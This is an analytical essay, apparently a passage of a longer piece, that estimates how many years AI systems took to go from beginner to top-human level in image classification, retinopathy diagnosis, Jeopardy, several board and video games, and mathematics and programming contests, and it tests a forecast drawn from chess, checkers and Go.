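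*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct recent comparison between people and a model. Trained annotators looked again at photographs on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, without knowing which labels came from the model. In about half of the cases, they switched to its label or added it to their own. This puts GPT-4o fairly close to the annotators on hard photographs but not clearly ahead, since they rejected its label in the other half and, when they accepted it, sometimes kept their own as well.

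Volkov and colleagues conclude that such models now routinely match or exceed untrained crowd workers at labelling. They found that trained people working with a model did better than either alone. Their new labels can't be used to show that a program beats these annotators, because the annotators' own judgements define the correct answers.

### Why the measured range is so narrow

Carlsen is the best of millions of chess players, and the top players have trained since childhood and competed against each other for years. Nobody trains or competes like this on ImageNet. The better of the two annotators in 2014 labelled about 2,000 photographs in total, which took about 33 hours at roughly one a minute.

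More practice would probably have helped the human annotators a lot. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the better annotator's errors to confusing similar things, mostly animals, and expected specialists to make fewer of these errors. They attributed another 24% to not knowing that a category existed, and expected more practice to reduce these. Shankar and colleagues also thought their own labellers could have improved with longer training.

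The bottom of the range is also too high. A chess beginner has only just learned the game, but an adult who tries ImageNet for the first time has been recognising cups, dogs and bicycles for decades. This adult mainly needs to learn the category list and some unusual animals, and even the expert has had only about a week's work on the task.

If chess had been measured this way, with a keen novice rated 1200 as the best player tested, machines would have had to climb only 400 points from beginner level. At their average of 43 points a year, the same machines would have crossed the range in about nine years instead of 49.

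An expert level based on a few briefly trained people is almost certainly too low, which shortens the estimate because machines reach a low target sooner. A small sample can also lengthen the estimate if its beginner is unusually weak. Three years is best read as the time machines took to pass one moderately practised person on one set of labels.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the back of the eye, so programs can be compared with real experts, but nobody seems to have measured how well beginners do.

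Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a doctor or program detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Calling everyone sick gives perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither number alone is enough to judge a diagnostician. A simple way to combine them is to add the two percentages and subtract 100, which gives 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect record.

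AI Impacts defined expert level as the average performance of 14 ophthalmologists. The studies it used usually treated the pooled judgement of several experts as the correct diagnosis and scored each individual against it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ophthalmologists, average | 82% | 95% | 77 |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 72 |
| Program of 2007 | 86% | 77% | 63 |
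| Program of 2013 | 97% | 59% | 56 |
| Another team's program, 2016 | 94% | 72% | 66 |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 91 |

AI Impacts concludes that programs took "around ten years" to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. Twenty years is the better estimate if the first program was as good as its result suggests.

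That is doubtful. On the combined score, the 1996 program beat every later one in the table until Google's, which would mean the field went backwards for two decades. More likely, the studies used different patients, photographs and standards of diagnosis. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns against comparing results across studies for this reason.

The twenty years for retinopathy diagnosis also cover only a small part of the human range, at the top. Machines apparently took longer to cross those last few points than to cross the whole measured range on ImageNet. Yet the two crossings ended close together, in 2015 and 2016, after deep neural networks had become the standard method for images. The retinopathy figure is longer largely because it starts from an early program built in 1996, while the ImageNet test began only two years before AlexNet.

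The end date depends on which doctors count as the best. The average performance of 14 ophthalmologists is well below that of the best human. In a study covered by Health Data Management (*Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy*), general ophthalmologists working alone were significantly less accurate than the program, but retina specialists were about as accurate. With the program's help, the specialists did better than the program alone.

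Results in ordinary clinics are less impressive than Google's. Retinal Physician describes a test of seven programs on the same photographs of 23,724 US veterans. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than the people who normally grade such photographs.

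## Jeopardy: a measured segment and a guessed remainder

AI Impacts estimates that AI took at least a decade to cross the human range at Jeopardy, an American television quiz show. Only two or three years of that were observed, covering only the top of the range, from a weaker champion's level to beyond the best player's. The rest is a guess based on other games. As with diabetic retinopathy, there is no record of a program at beginner level.

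### What the quiz demands

In Jeopardy, three contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject, and the clues are often indirect. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project to build IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, gives the example of a clue about a man who, on hearing that George Mallory's body had been found, told reporters he still thought he was first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, and a player has to think of Mount Everest to get it, though the clue doesn't mention the mountain.

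When the host finishes reading a clue, a light comes on and contestants may buzz. The first to buzz gets to answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one loses the same amount and lets the opponents buzz in. Buzzing before the light comes on blocks a contestant's buzzer for half a second. Four clues in each game (three Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy) involve no buzzer race. Players bet on these before seeing the clue and must then answer.

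A program has about three seconds to work out what the clue is asking, find possible answers, estimate how likely the best one is to be right, and decide whether to buzz.

### How Watson answered a clue

At the end of 2006, Ferrucci's group estimated that a program could reach champion level in three to five years. It took about two dozen researchers four years. Watson's question-answering software, DeepQA, had no internet connection during play and relied on a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literature. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe how it worked:

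1. DeepQA analysed the clue to determine what kind of thing the answer was, such as a country or a film, and split clues that combined several facts.
2. It searched its collection and produced several hundred candidate answers.
3. Quick tests cut these to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate, it searched for more evidence, which over 50 small programs scored in different ways. One clue asked who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A check of dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.
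5. It merged different names for the same answer, then combined the scores into a confidence level, using weights it had learned from clues with known answers.

The second step, the search, included the right answer among its top 250 candidates for only about 85% of clues, and later steps couldn't recover an answer it had missed.

Watson buzzed when its confidence was above a threshold. According to *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), the threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind. In Final Jeopardy it had to answer however unsure it was, which led to its best-known mistake. Asked for a US city, it answered Toronto with 14% confidence, ahead of the correct answer, Chicago, at 11%.

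### The progress chart

IBM's researchers tracked DeepQA by plotting its precision, the share of attempted clues it got right, against the share of clues it attempted. Each version appears as a curve because a program can usually raise its precision by attempting only the clues on which its confidence is highest. Suppose a program's best answer is right for 40% of clues. It could attempt half the clues with 80% precision if its confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but its precision would stay at 40% however few it attempted if those scores were unrelated to whether its answers were right.

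The chart has one point for the human winner of each of nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues with 85–95% precision. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues with 92% precision.

The cloud understates how much the winners knew, because they could answer only when they beat two opponents to the buzzer. DeepQA had no opponents in its tests. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimated how often people try to buzz, whether or not they buzz first. Multiplying that rate by precision gives a fairer comparison.

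| Player | Clues attempted | Precision | Attempted and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestant | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| Ten best players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | 85% | 60% |

At the end of 2008, DeepQA was still slightly below the average contestant. The 2010 version was above average but well short of the best. An extended chart in IBM Research slides (2010) runs to November 2010, by which time Watson regularly played at the level of human winners.

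Progress slowed as the program improved. IBM spent four weeks adapting an older question-answering system to Jeopardy, and the system got 13% of all clues right. DeepQA passed 50% by September 2008 but was only slightly above 67% in 2010. In the televised match it got 75.4% of the clues right. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) takes the 75.4% figure from an earlier analysis. The remaining clues were the hardest, and Watson also did worse on clues from after 2002, when the show's writers began to make them more playful.

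Results from practice games confirm that Watson improved. Between October 2009 and March 2010, it won 64% of 73 games against typical contestants, whereas three equally good players would each win about a third. In autumn 2010, an improved version won 71% of 55 games against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions. Watson then beat Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best players ever, in a two-game match recorded in January 2011.

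So AI Impacts' figure of two or three years looks about right, though the starting level was closer to the average contestant's than to a champion's. Even the average contestant is far from a beginner, since everyone on the show has passed a 50-question test.

### Where the decade comes from

AI Impacts didn't know how far a champion is from a beginner, but wrote that it would be surprised if that distance were less than four times the one it had observed, "given the situation in other games". If equal distances take equal time, that distance would take 8 to 12 years, four times the two or three years observed. Adding the observed years gives 10 to 15 years for the whole crossing, and "at least a decade" is the low end of that range.

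The Jeopardy estimate relies on a factor of four taken from other games, so it can't be evidence that Jeopardy resembles them. AI Impacts lists it alongside chess, Go and checkers, and concludes from the list that crossings take on the order of decades. Most of the examples are board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. The only exception besides Jeopardy is robots handling objects, which were still at the low end of the human range. Jeopardy therefore seems to be the one case that extends the pattern beyond board games, but most of its estimated decade is extrapolated from them.

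The other games don't consistently give a factor of four either. The table splits each game's crossing at a fairly strong human level and applies the resulting ratio to Jeopardy's two or three years.

| Where the crossing is divided | Years below | Years above | Ratio | Implied crossing for Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, at the games with Nealey | 7 | 31 | 0.2 | about 2½–4 years |
| Chess, at master level | 24 | 25 | 1 | about 4–6 years |
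| The guess for Jeopardy | – | – | 4 | 10–15 years |
| Go, at the first win over a professional | at least 28 | 1.6 | about 18 | 38–57 years |

These dividing points aren't equivalent, and nobody knows which is closest to an ordinary Jeopardy champion. The same method gives results from under three years to more than fifty, depending on the game.

DeepQA's record suggests a short crossing. An untrained viewer probably gets more than 13% of the clues right but fewer than 50%, since the average contestant correctly answers about 53%. If so, programs passed beginner level between early 2007, when the older system scored 13%, and September 2008, and the crossing took roughly two to four years. It could have taken longer, because IBM put little work into adapting the older system, and a serious attempt might have reached beginner level years earlier.

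This estimate also doesn't account for speed. At the end of 2008, DeepQA needed two hours per clue on a single processor, too slow to play the quiz. IBM then divided the work among more than 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to a few seconds. By the time Watson could play real games against former contestants, it was already winning most of them, so there is no record of it playing at a beginner's level under the show's time limit.

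Concentrated effort helps explain the pace. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, for a total of over 1,200 processor-years.

### The buzzer

Watson finished the match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. The margin greatly overstates how much Watson knew.

People take a few tenths of a second to react to the light. Watson received an electronic signal instead and could press its buzzer within about eight milliseconds. Contestants could try to anticipate the light, but they lost half a second if they pressed too early. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the very best players all tried to buzz, Watson would be first about 70% of the time, compared with a third if all three had equal reflexes.

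This advantage alone could produce a lopsided game between equally knowledgeable players. If three players each attempt 85.5% of clues, like the ten best humans, and decide independently, a player who wins 70% of contested buzzes would get the first chance to answer about 60% of the clues. Each opponent would get about 20%.

Watson and the best humans were close in knowledge. Watson was right on about 75% of the match clues, counting its low-confidence answers. The ten best players attempt and get right about 78%. Two games contain at most 122 clues, so the difference is too small to mean much. Watson also did not have to answer some of the show's usual clues, because IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out any that used pictures or sound or needed a spoken explanation.

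Watson's betting and choice of clues also helped it win. In simulations by Tesauro and colleagues, it won 50% of games with simple strategies and 70% with its advanced ones, while answering clues equally well.

Watson also needed to know the answers to win, because a fast buzzer hurts a player who doesn't. It was right on 94.1% of the clues it chose to attempt. Jennings had expected it to rely on shallow tricks, but in an essay that Gruber (2011) quotes, he wrote that its techniques for working through a clue sounded just like his own. The match is good evidence that Watson had equalled the best human players at Jeopardy as IBM and the producers set it up, but weak evidence that it knew more than those players.

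### Language models on the same clues

In *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*, O'Leary gave the match clues to two chatbots of the early 2020s. Both roughly matched Watson's accuracy on the clues where its confidence had been high. But the clues had been public for years, so they may have been in the chatbots' training data.

In a much larger test, Noever and McKee gave 529,939 clues from 41 seasons to Qwen2.5-14B, a free language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It answered 67% correctly, typically in under a second per clue. Its lowest score was 48%, on Final Jeopardy clues, where the average contestant scores 50% and the ten best players score 66%. It scored 65% overall on clues that aired after its training data ended, so it was not relying much on memorised clues.

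For the practice games, the producers supplied clues from episodes that had not yet aired, and Watson still won most of its games. This contradicts Noever and McKee's claim that Watson would have scored zero on new clues because IBM had fixed its collection in advance. Watson could answer a new clue if the collection contained the relevant facts.

The strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, correctly answered 96% of a sample of 300 older clues and 95% of 300 newer ones. The newer clues date from 2025, after Qwen's training data ended, but Opus 4.8 is a 2026 model and may have seen some of them. None of these tests involved opponents or buzzers. Jennings, who now hosts the show, told Fox News that current language models would easily beat Watson, but nobody seems to have held such a match.

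Even if memorisation accounts for several points of the 95%, Opus 4.8 gets clearly more clues right than the ten best players, who attempt and correctly answer roughly 78%. If the crossing depends on knowledge alone, it ended between 2011, when Watson was about level with those players, and 2026.

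## Testing the pattern on other games

AI Impacts filled in the missing part of its Jeopardy estimate by assuming that quiz shows resemble other games. A better use of older games is to make a forecast from their crossing times and test it on games that weren't used to make it. Othello, backgammon, shogi (Japanese chess), two-player no-limit poker and the video game Dota 2 are good candidates, because programs have beaten champions or leading professionals at all five.

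### The forecast

AI Impacts estimates that the crossing took 49 years for chess, 38 for checkers and at least 30 for Go. It makes sense to work with the logarithms of these figures, because doubling and halving are then steps of equal size and the result can't be a negative number of years. The natural logarithms are 3.89, 3.64 and 3.40. Their mean is 3.64, which corresponds to about 38 years, and their standard deviation is 0.245.

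Three games are too few to pin down either the true average or the true spread, and a forecast has to allow for both. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval for the next game is

exp(m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n))

Here m is the mean, s the standard deviation and n the number of games. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.92 for three games. The formula gives exp(3.64 ± 0.83), or roughly 17 to 87 years. Treating 0.245 as the exact standard deviation would give 26 to 57 years, which is far too narrow.

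The Go figure of 30 years is a lower bound. If Go took 49 years, the longest time the evidence allows, the centre moves up to 45 years and the interval becomes 27 to 74. Using 30 therefore makes the forecast allow shorter crossings. An interval as wide as 17 to 87 years is easy to hit, so a miss is stronger evidence against the pattern than a hit is for it.

### Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. They flip any line of the opponent's discs they trap to their own colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Goro Hasegawa invented the modern game in 1973, according to Murakami's *Othello* (2000), though similar games existed in the nineteenth century. Magazines were printing programs for it by 1977. Nobody seems to have tested those programs against beginners, but 1977 is a reasonable start date because beginners play badly too. The obvious strategy of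 capturing as many discs as possible fails. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981) describes a game in which a program led by 32 discs to 2 at the halfway point and lost 51–13.

Rosenbloom's own program, Iago, won that game. In June 1980 an early version came fifth out of eight in a mixed tournament. It lost to both human entrants, the world champion Hiroshi Inoue and the US champion Jonathan Cerf, though each lost to one of the programs. In January 1981 an improved Iago won all eight of its games in a tournament for programs only. Cerf, by then world champion, wrote that the top programs were "equal (if not superior) to the best human players". He declined to play Iago, saying his schedule was full and would stay full.

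The 1981 date therefore depends on one expert's opinion. Michael Buro's program Logistello settled the question in August 1997 by beating the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. An equally good player would win all six games about one time in 64. Murakami had also been able to prepare. *Frequently asked questions about the match* notes that hundreds of Logistello's games were available, whereas Kasparov had known almost nothing about Deep Blue. *Tournament Results* also records that Logistello beat Tetsuya Nakajima 2–0 the month before.

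Murakami had expected to lose and hoped to win one game, so programs had probably passed the best humans some time earlier. They took between 4 and 20 years to cross the human range, and the 4-year figure assumes Cerf was right.

Both figures are short next to the 38 years for checkers. Spending doesn't explain the difference, since Iago took about five months of one person's work. Othello's late start explains more of it, because programmers already had alpha-beta search and two decades of experience with chess and checkers programs when the game came out. Othello also suits computers unusually well, because a single move can flip up to 18 discs in up to eight directions, which makes later positions very hard for a person to picture. Murakami could follow several lines 10 to 15 moves ahead, while Logistello checked every line to 14 moves and could work out the last 24 squares perfectly in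 about six minutes.

The best humans were probably also weaker in 1981 than they later became. They had studied the game for at most eight years, and Rosenbloom thought the only English-language book on it was more misleading than helpful. The ImageNet crossing was short partly for the same reason.

### Backgammon

The search methods that worked in chess work poorly in backgammon because of the dice. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so the number of possible positions grows several hundredfold with every turn. Programs therefore have to rely mainly on evaluating the current position.

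In 1979 Hans Berliner's backgammon program BKG won a short match against the world champion. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports an estimate by the former world champion Bill Robertie that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against the world's best, where a normal win is worth one point. On that estimate, BKG was about a strong intermediate player and had been lucky, so the match is not evidence that the program crossed the human range within a decade.

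Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon did reach the top. It was a neural network that learned by playing itself. After each move it adjusted its earlier estimates of who would win towards its newest one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them towards the actual result. It started with random play, and an experimental version given only the positions of the pieces reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features of the position, which made it much stronger.

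| Version | Year | Games against top players | Points won or lost | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The apparent tie in the last row, where Robertie was the opponent in all 40 games, is weaker evidence than it seems. Every game moves the score by at least one point, so even between equal players the average over 40 games has a standard error of at least 0.16 points. The resulting margin of error, about 0.3 points either way, is almost as large as the gap between BKG and the best humans.

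Better evidence comes from checking individual decisions. In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls to see which move does best. *TD Gammon* reports that, measured this way, the program lost about 0.18 points a game through mistakes and Robertie lost 0.27. Because a computer judged the moves, the results could favour the kinds of moves computers tend to make. But Kit Woolsey, one of the top-rated players in the world, also thought the program's judgement of positions was far better than his own. A stronger version followed in 1995, so an end date between 1993 and 1995 seems sound.

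The start is harder to date. Tesauro found that a program that only adds up fixed values for features of the board can beat a typical beginner, so BKG probably passed that level early in its development in the 1970s. That puts the crossing at 14 to 25 years.

Chance seems to have both hindered and helped backgammon programs. It ruled out deep search, so for years programmers had to imitate human experts, with modest results. But it also made self-play easier. Tesauro points out that dice force a program into positions it would not choose, guarantee that even random games eventually finish, and make winning chances change smoothly from one position to the next. Once he used self-play, his program went from clearly behind the best humans to about level with them in two years.

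### Shogi

Shogi is much closer to the games behind the forecast. It resembles chess, except that players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which gives them far more possible moves. Programmers in Japan were working on shogi programs by the mid-1970s. In 2013 programs beat active professionals in public matches, and in 2017 Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato 2–0. Sato held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi.

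A program exactly as good as Sato would win twice in a row one time in four, so the two wins alone are weak evidence that the program was better. The date is more convincing because the wins followed four years of victories over professionals. The start date is less certain, since the first programs may have been weaker than beginners for some years. If they reached beginner level between 1975 and 1985, the crossing took about 28 to 42 years.

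That matches the forecast, probably because shogi shared so much with chess. Like chess, it had an early start, a long human tradition and people who steadily improved search and evaluation. Self-play from random moves arrived too late to shorten the time programs took to cross the human range. Ponanza had already beaten Sato by the time DeepMind's AlphaZero passed Elmo, the computer champion of May 2017, after two hours of training.

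### Poker

In Texas hold 'em, players bet on hands made from their own hidden cards and shared face-up cards. The limit version fixes the size of bets, while in no-limit a player can bet up to all their chips. The earliest serious program in *AI Performance on Human Tasks* is Mike Caro's ORAC, which played both versions. It reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private in 1983, then lost most of its games against champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. It was probably better than a first-time player, though there is no official record of its results.

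Search alone cannot find the best move when cards are hidden, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent thinks the player may be holding. If a program never bluffs, opponents can judge its hand from its bets. The methods that worked came late. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, has a program play through the game repeatedly and record, at each decision, how much better every other action would have done. The program then shifts towards the actions that would have done better. With two players, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

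The University of Alberta's program Polaris used this method in 2007. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's Claudico finished behind its professional opponents at no-limit poker, though the result was a statistical tie. It sometimes made strange bets, such as $19,000 to win a pot of $700. Its successor, Libratus, beat four leading professionals by a wide margin in January 2017. This is the firmest end date of the five because they played 120,000 hands, enough to largely rule out luck, unlike TD-Gammon's 40 games.

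The crossing took 34 years counting from ORAC, or ten counting from Polaris, which *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes as the next program to play no-limit. Polaris was already well past beginner level, so the true figure is probably between the two.

For limit hold 'em, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years from "better than average" to superhuman, ending in 2015. That year the program Cepheus essentially solved the two-player game, a much stricter standard than matching the best human. An earlier program, Polaris, had narrowly lost to two professionals and then beaten a team of six. Ending the count with that win would cut the 18 years to about ten.

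### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one hero. As in StarCraft, play is continuous and each side sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that learned by self-play, was beating amateur teams in mid-2018. It lost both its games against professionals that August, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019.

The games against OG used 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and the program read the state of the game directly instead of from a screen. Two wins are again weak evidence. OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won more than 99% of over 7,000 games, though few of those opponents were near OG's level. It had probably reached the top of the human range at the restricted game. No one has shown this for the full game, so AI may not yet have crossed the whole human range there.

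In the restricted game, the crossing took at most six years if the computer players available at Dota 2's release in 2013 could already beat a newcomer, and about one year if OpenAI's program was the first that could. The obvious explanation for the speed is concentrated spending. By OpenAI's count, its program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. The late start also helped, because nobody could have bought that much computation in the 1990s.

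### How the forecast did

| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time | Within 17–87 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | about 1977 | 1981–1997 | 4–20 years | only on the latest end dates |
| Backgammon | 1970s | 1993–1995 | 14–25 years | probably |
| Shogi | 1975–1985 | 2013–2017 | 28–42 years | yes |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 1983–2007 | 2017 | 10–34 years | depends on the start date |
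| Dota 2, restricted | 2013–2018 | 2019 | 1–6 years | no |

If we use the longest crossing time for every game, the forecast misses only Dota 2. One miss is unremarkable, because a sound 90% interval would miss at least one of five independent cases about 41% of the time. If we use the shortest times, the forecast misses every game except shogi, and a sound interval would do that badly less than once in two thousand tries. Whether the forecast holds up therefore depends heavily on how one reads a few poor records from the 1970s and 1980s.

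It is clearer that the forecast tends to be too slow. Whichever of these dates are used, four of the five games were crossed faster than the central forecast of 38 years, and shogi may have been too. If Go took 49 years, the forecast looks even worse, because its interval then starts at 27 years and also excludes Othello and backgammon. Even with the original interval, the forecast gives only about a 1% chance of a crossing in six years or less.

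So the times for the three board games are a fair guide to the time for another old board game that programmers took up early and attacked with search. They are too long for games that programmers took up later. None of the five new cases took longer than chess, but the list includes only games that machines have already won, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

### Shared methods and shared dates

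The five new games share many of the same people and ideas, so they provide less evidence than five independent cases would. David Levy, who had bet against the chess programs, co-wrote one of Iago's rivals, and Berliner advised Rosenbloom on Iago. Programs for chess, checkers, Othello and shogi all used alpha-beta search. Tesauro was partly inspired by Samuel's checkers program, and self-play neural networks later succeeded in Go and Dota 2. All the games benefited from the same improvement in computers.

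This makes the end dates bunch together. The latest end dates for backgammon, checkers and Othello are between 1993 and 1997, and the usual end dates for Go, shogi and no-limit poker all fall in or before 2017. The poker and Go programs used quite different methods, so a single breakthrough can't explain the second group. But if progress in computing largely sets the end date, the crossing time mostly measures how early somebody wrote the first program. A game invented in 1973 would then have a shorter crossing than one researchers first tried in the 1950s, even if both were equally hard.

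A forecast of 38 years would now be far too long for a new board game with no hidden information. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules in hours, and a laboratory could try the same approach on the new game as soon as someone published its rules.

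## Programming and mathematics contests: language models since 2021

A program can learn a board game by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming contests have no opponent to play against, and their problems are written in ordinary language. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, went from roughly beginner level to the level of the best contestants in both within about five years, compared with 30 to 49 years for programs in chess, checkers and Go. The five-year figure depends on counting from around 2021, and programs that could solve some school mathematics are much older.

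### Passing 40% and 90% on MATH

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. A model has to produce a final answer, such as 2/3, and a computer compares it with the correct one. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports how six university students did on 20 of the problems, with an hour to work and all calculations done by hand. A doctoral student in computer science who doesn't especially like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and a student who had reached the US national olympiad several times each got 18, or 90%.

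The models of early 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that at this rate a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which is more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, the largest model they tested. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

Fifteen months later, in June 2022, Google reported that its Minerva model scored about 50%, passing 40%. Minerva had only about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but Google had trained it further on mathematical text, and it worked through each problem step by step and gave the most common answer from many attempts. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in September 2024, scoring about 95% on a sample of 500 test problems. By the companies' own figures, models took two and a quarter years to go from the doctoral student's score to the gold medallist's.

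That is only a partial crossing. A doctoral student in computer science is no beginner, and the medallist lost marks only through arithmetic slips. Twenty problems are also too few to measure anyone's level precisely, since a person who gets 18 right might score anywhere from about 70% to 97% on the whole test. The problems are too easy to separate the best people from the very good, and *FIMO* (2023), in a comparison of datasets, counts no olympiad-level problems in MATH. Later models may also have been trained on the test, because many of the problems and their answers were online.

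### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO is a much better test of the top of the range. Contestants, who must be under 20, write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. According to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), gold medals go to the top twelfth of contestants, and the selection process filters out problems too similar to known ones.

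AI systems have gone from silver-medal level to full marks there in two years, but some results have had less scrutiny than others.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 | two outside mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | former medallists whom OpenAI chose |
| 2026 | Huawei, Xiaohongshu | 42 each | IMO graders, by the companies' account |
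| 2026 | Four other models | 42 each | AI agents |

According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), DeepMind's system took two to three days to solve four problems in 2024, while contestants get nine hours for all six. People also had to translate the problems into a formal language for it. In 2025 both companies' models worked from the ordinary text and solved five problems, exactly enough for gold. Five human contestants solved all six that year, so people still held the top places.

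In 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote, received the problems after the human contestants had finished, and the two companies had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded its solutions. The other four perfect scores come from Deedy Das, an investor who gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that agents based on Anthropic's model Claude marked these solutions. Claude agents therefore marked a model from their own developer, and a language model can miss a gap in a proof that a human grader would catch.

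Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, the maximum. If the companies' account is right, AI matched the best contestants in July 2026, but the scores can't show whether it was better than they were. The best teenagers also may not be the best people in the world at such problems.

The IMO can't show when AI entered the range of human performance, because most people with no contest training would score close to zero, and a program that solved nothing would already match them. Early successes were also limited. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) examines a 2022 claim that one system had proved ten IMO problems, and finds that the problems either dated from the 1960s or had simplified or faulty statements. LEGO-Prover, a 2024 system, proved only one of the 20 IMO problems in a standard test set, the first problem of the first olympiad in 1959.

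The MATH benchmark gives a better start date. Models probably passed a beginner's level sometime between early 2021, when they solved fewer than 7% of the problems, and June 2022, when Minerva solved half. Measured from then to the perfect IMO scores, the crossing took four to five years.

### From an average contestant to the best programmer

In a programming contest, people get a few hours to write programs that solve a handful of new problems. A server runs each program on hidden tests and gives credit only if it passes them all. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaCode, the first system to do about as well as an ordinary contestant. AlphaCode wrote a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, threw out those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted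 a few.

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten recent contests from the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median. They estimated its rating at 1238, higher than that of 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. The second comparison is more favorable because strong competitors enter more often. Everyone in it had chosen to enter contests, so AlphaCode was probably well past beginner level. The systems of 2021, which solved only about 1–5% of contest problems, are a more plausible starting point for timing AI's progress across the human range.

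| Year | Contest | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | 49th percentile | far ahead |
| 2025 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | second place | first place |
| 2025 | IOI | sixth place | first place |
| 2025 | ICPC World Finals | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| 2026 | AtCoder finals, algorithm | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| 2026 | IOI | 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

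At the IOI, the programming olympiad for school students, OpenAI's 2024 entry narrowly missed a bronze medal, and its 2025 entry finished behind only five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

The other human win in the table came at the 2025 finals of the AtCoder website's world tour, in Japan. The finals have an algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, and a heuristic division, where contestants seek the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. In the heuristic division, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model that had led for most of the ten hours. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world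 coding competition* (2026).

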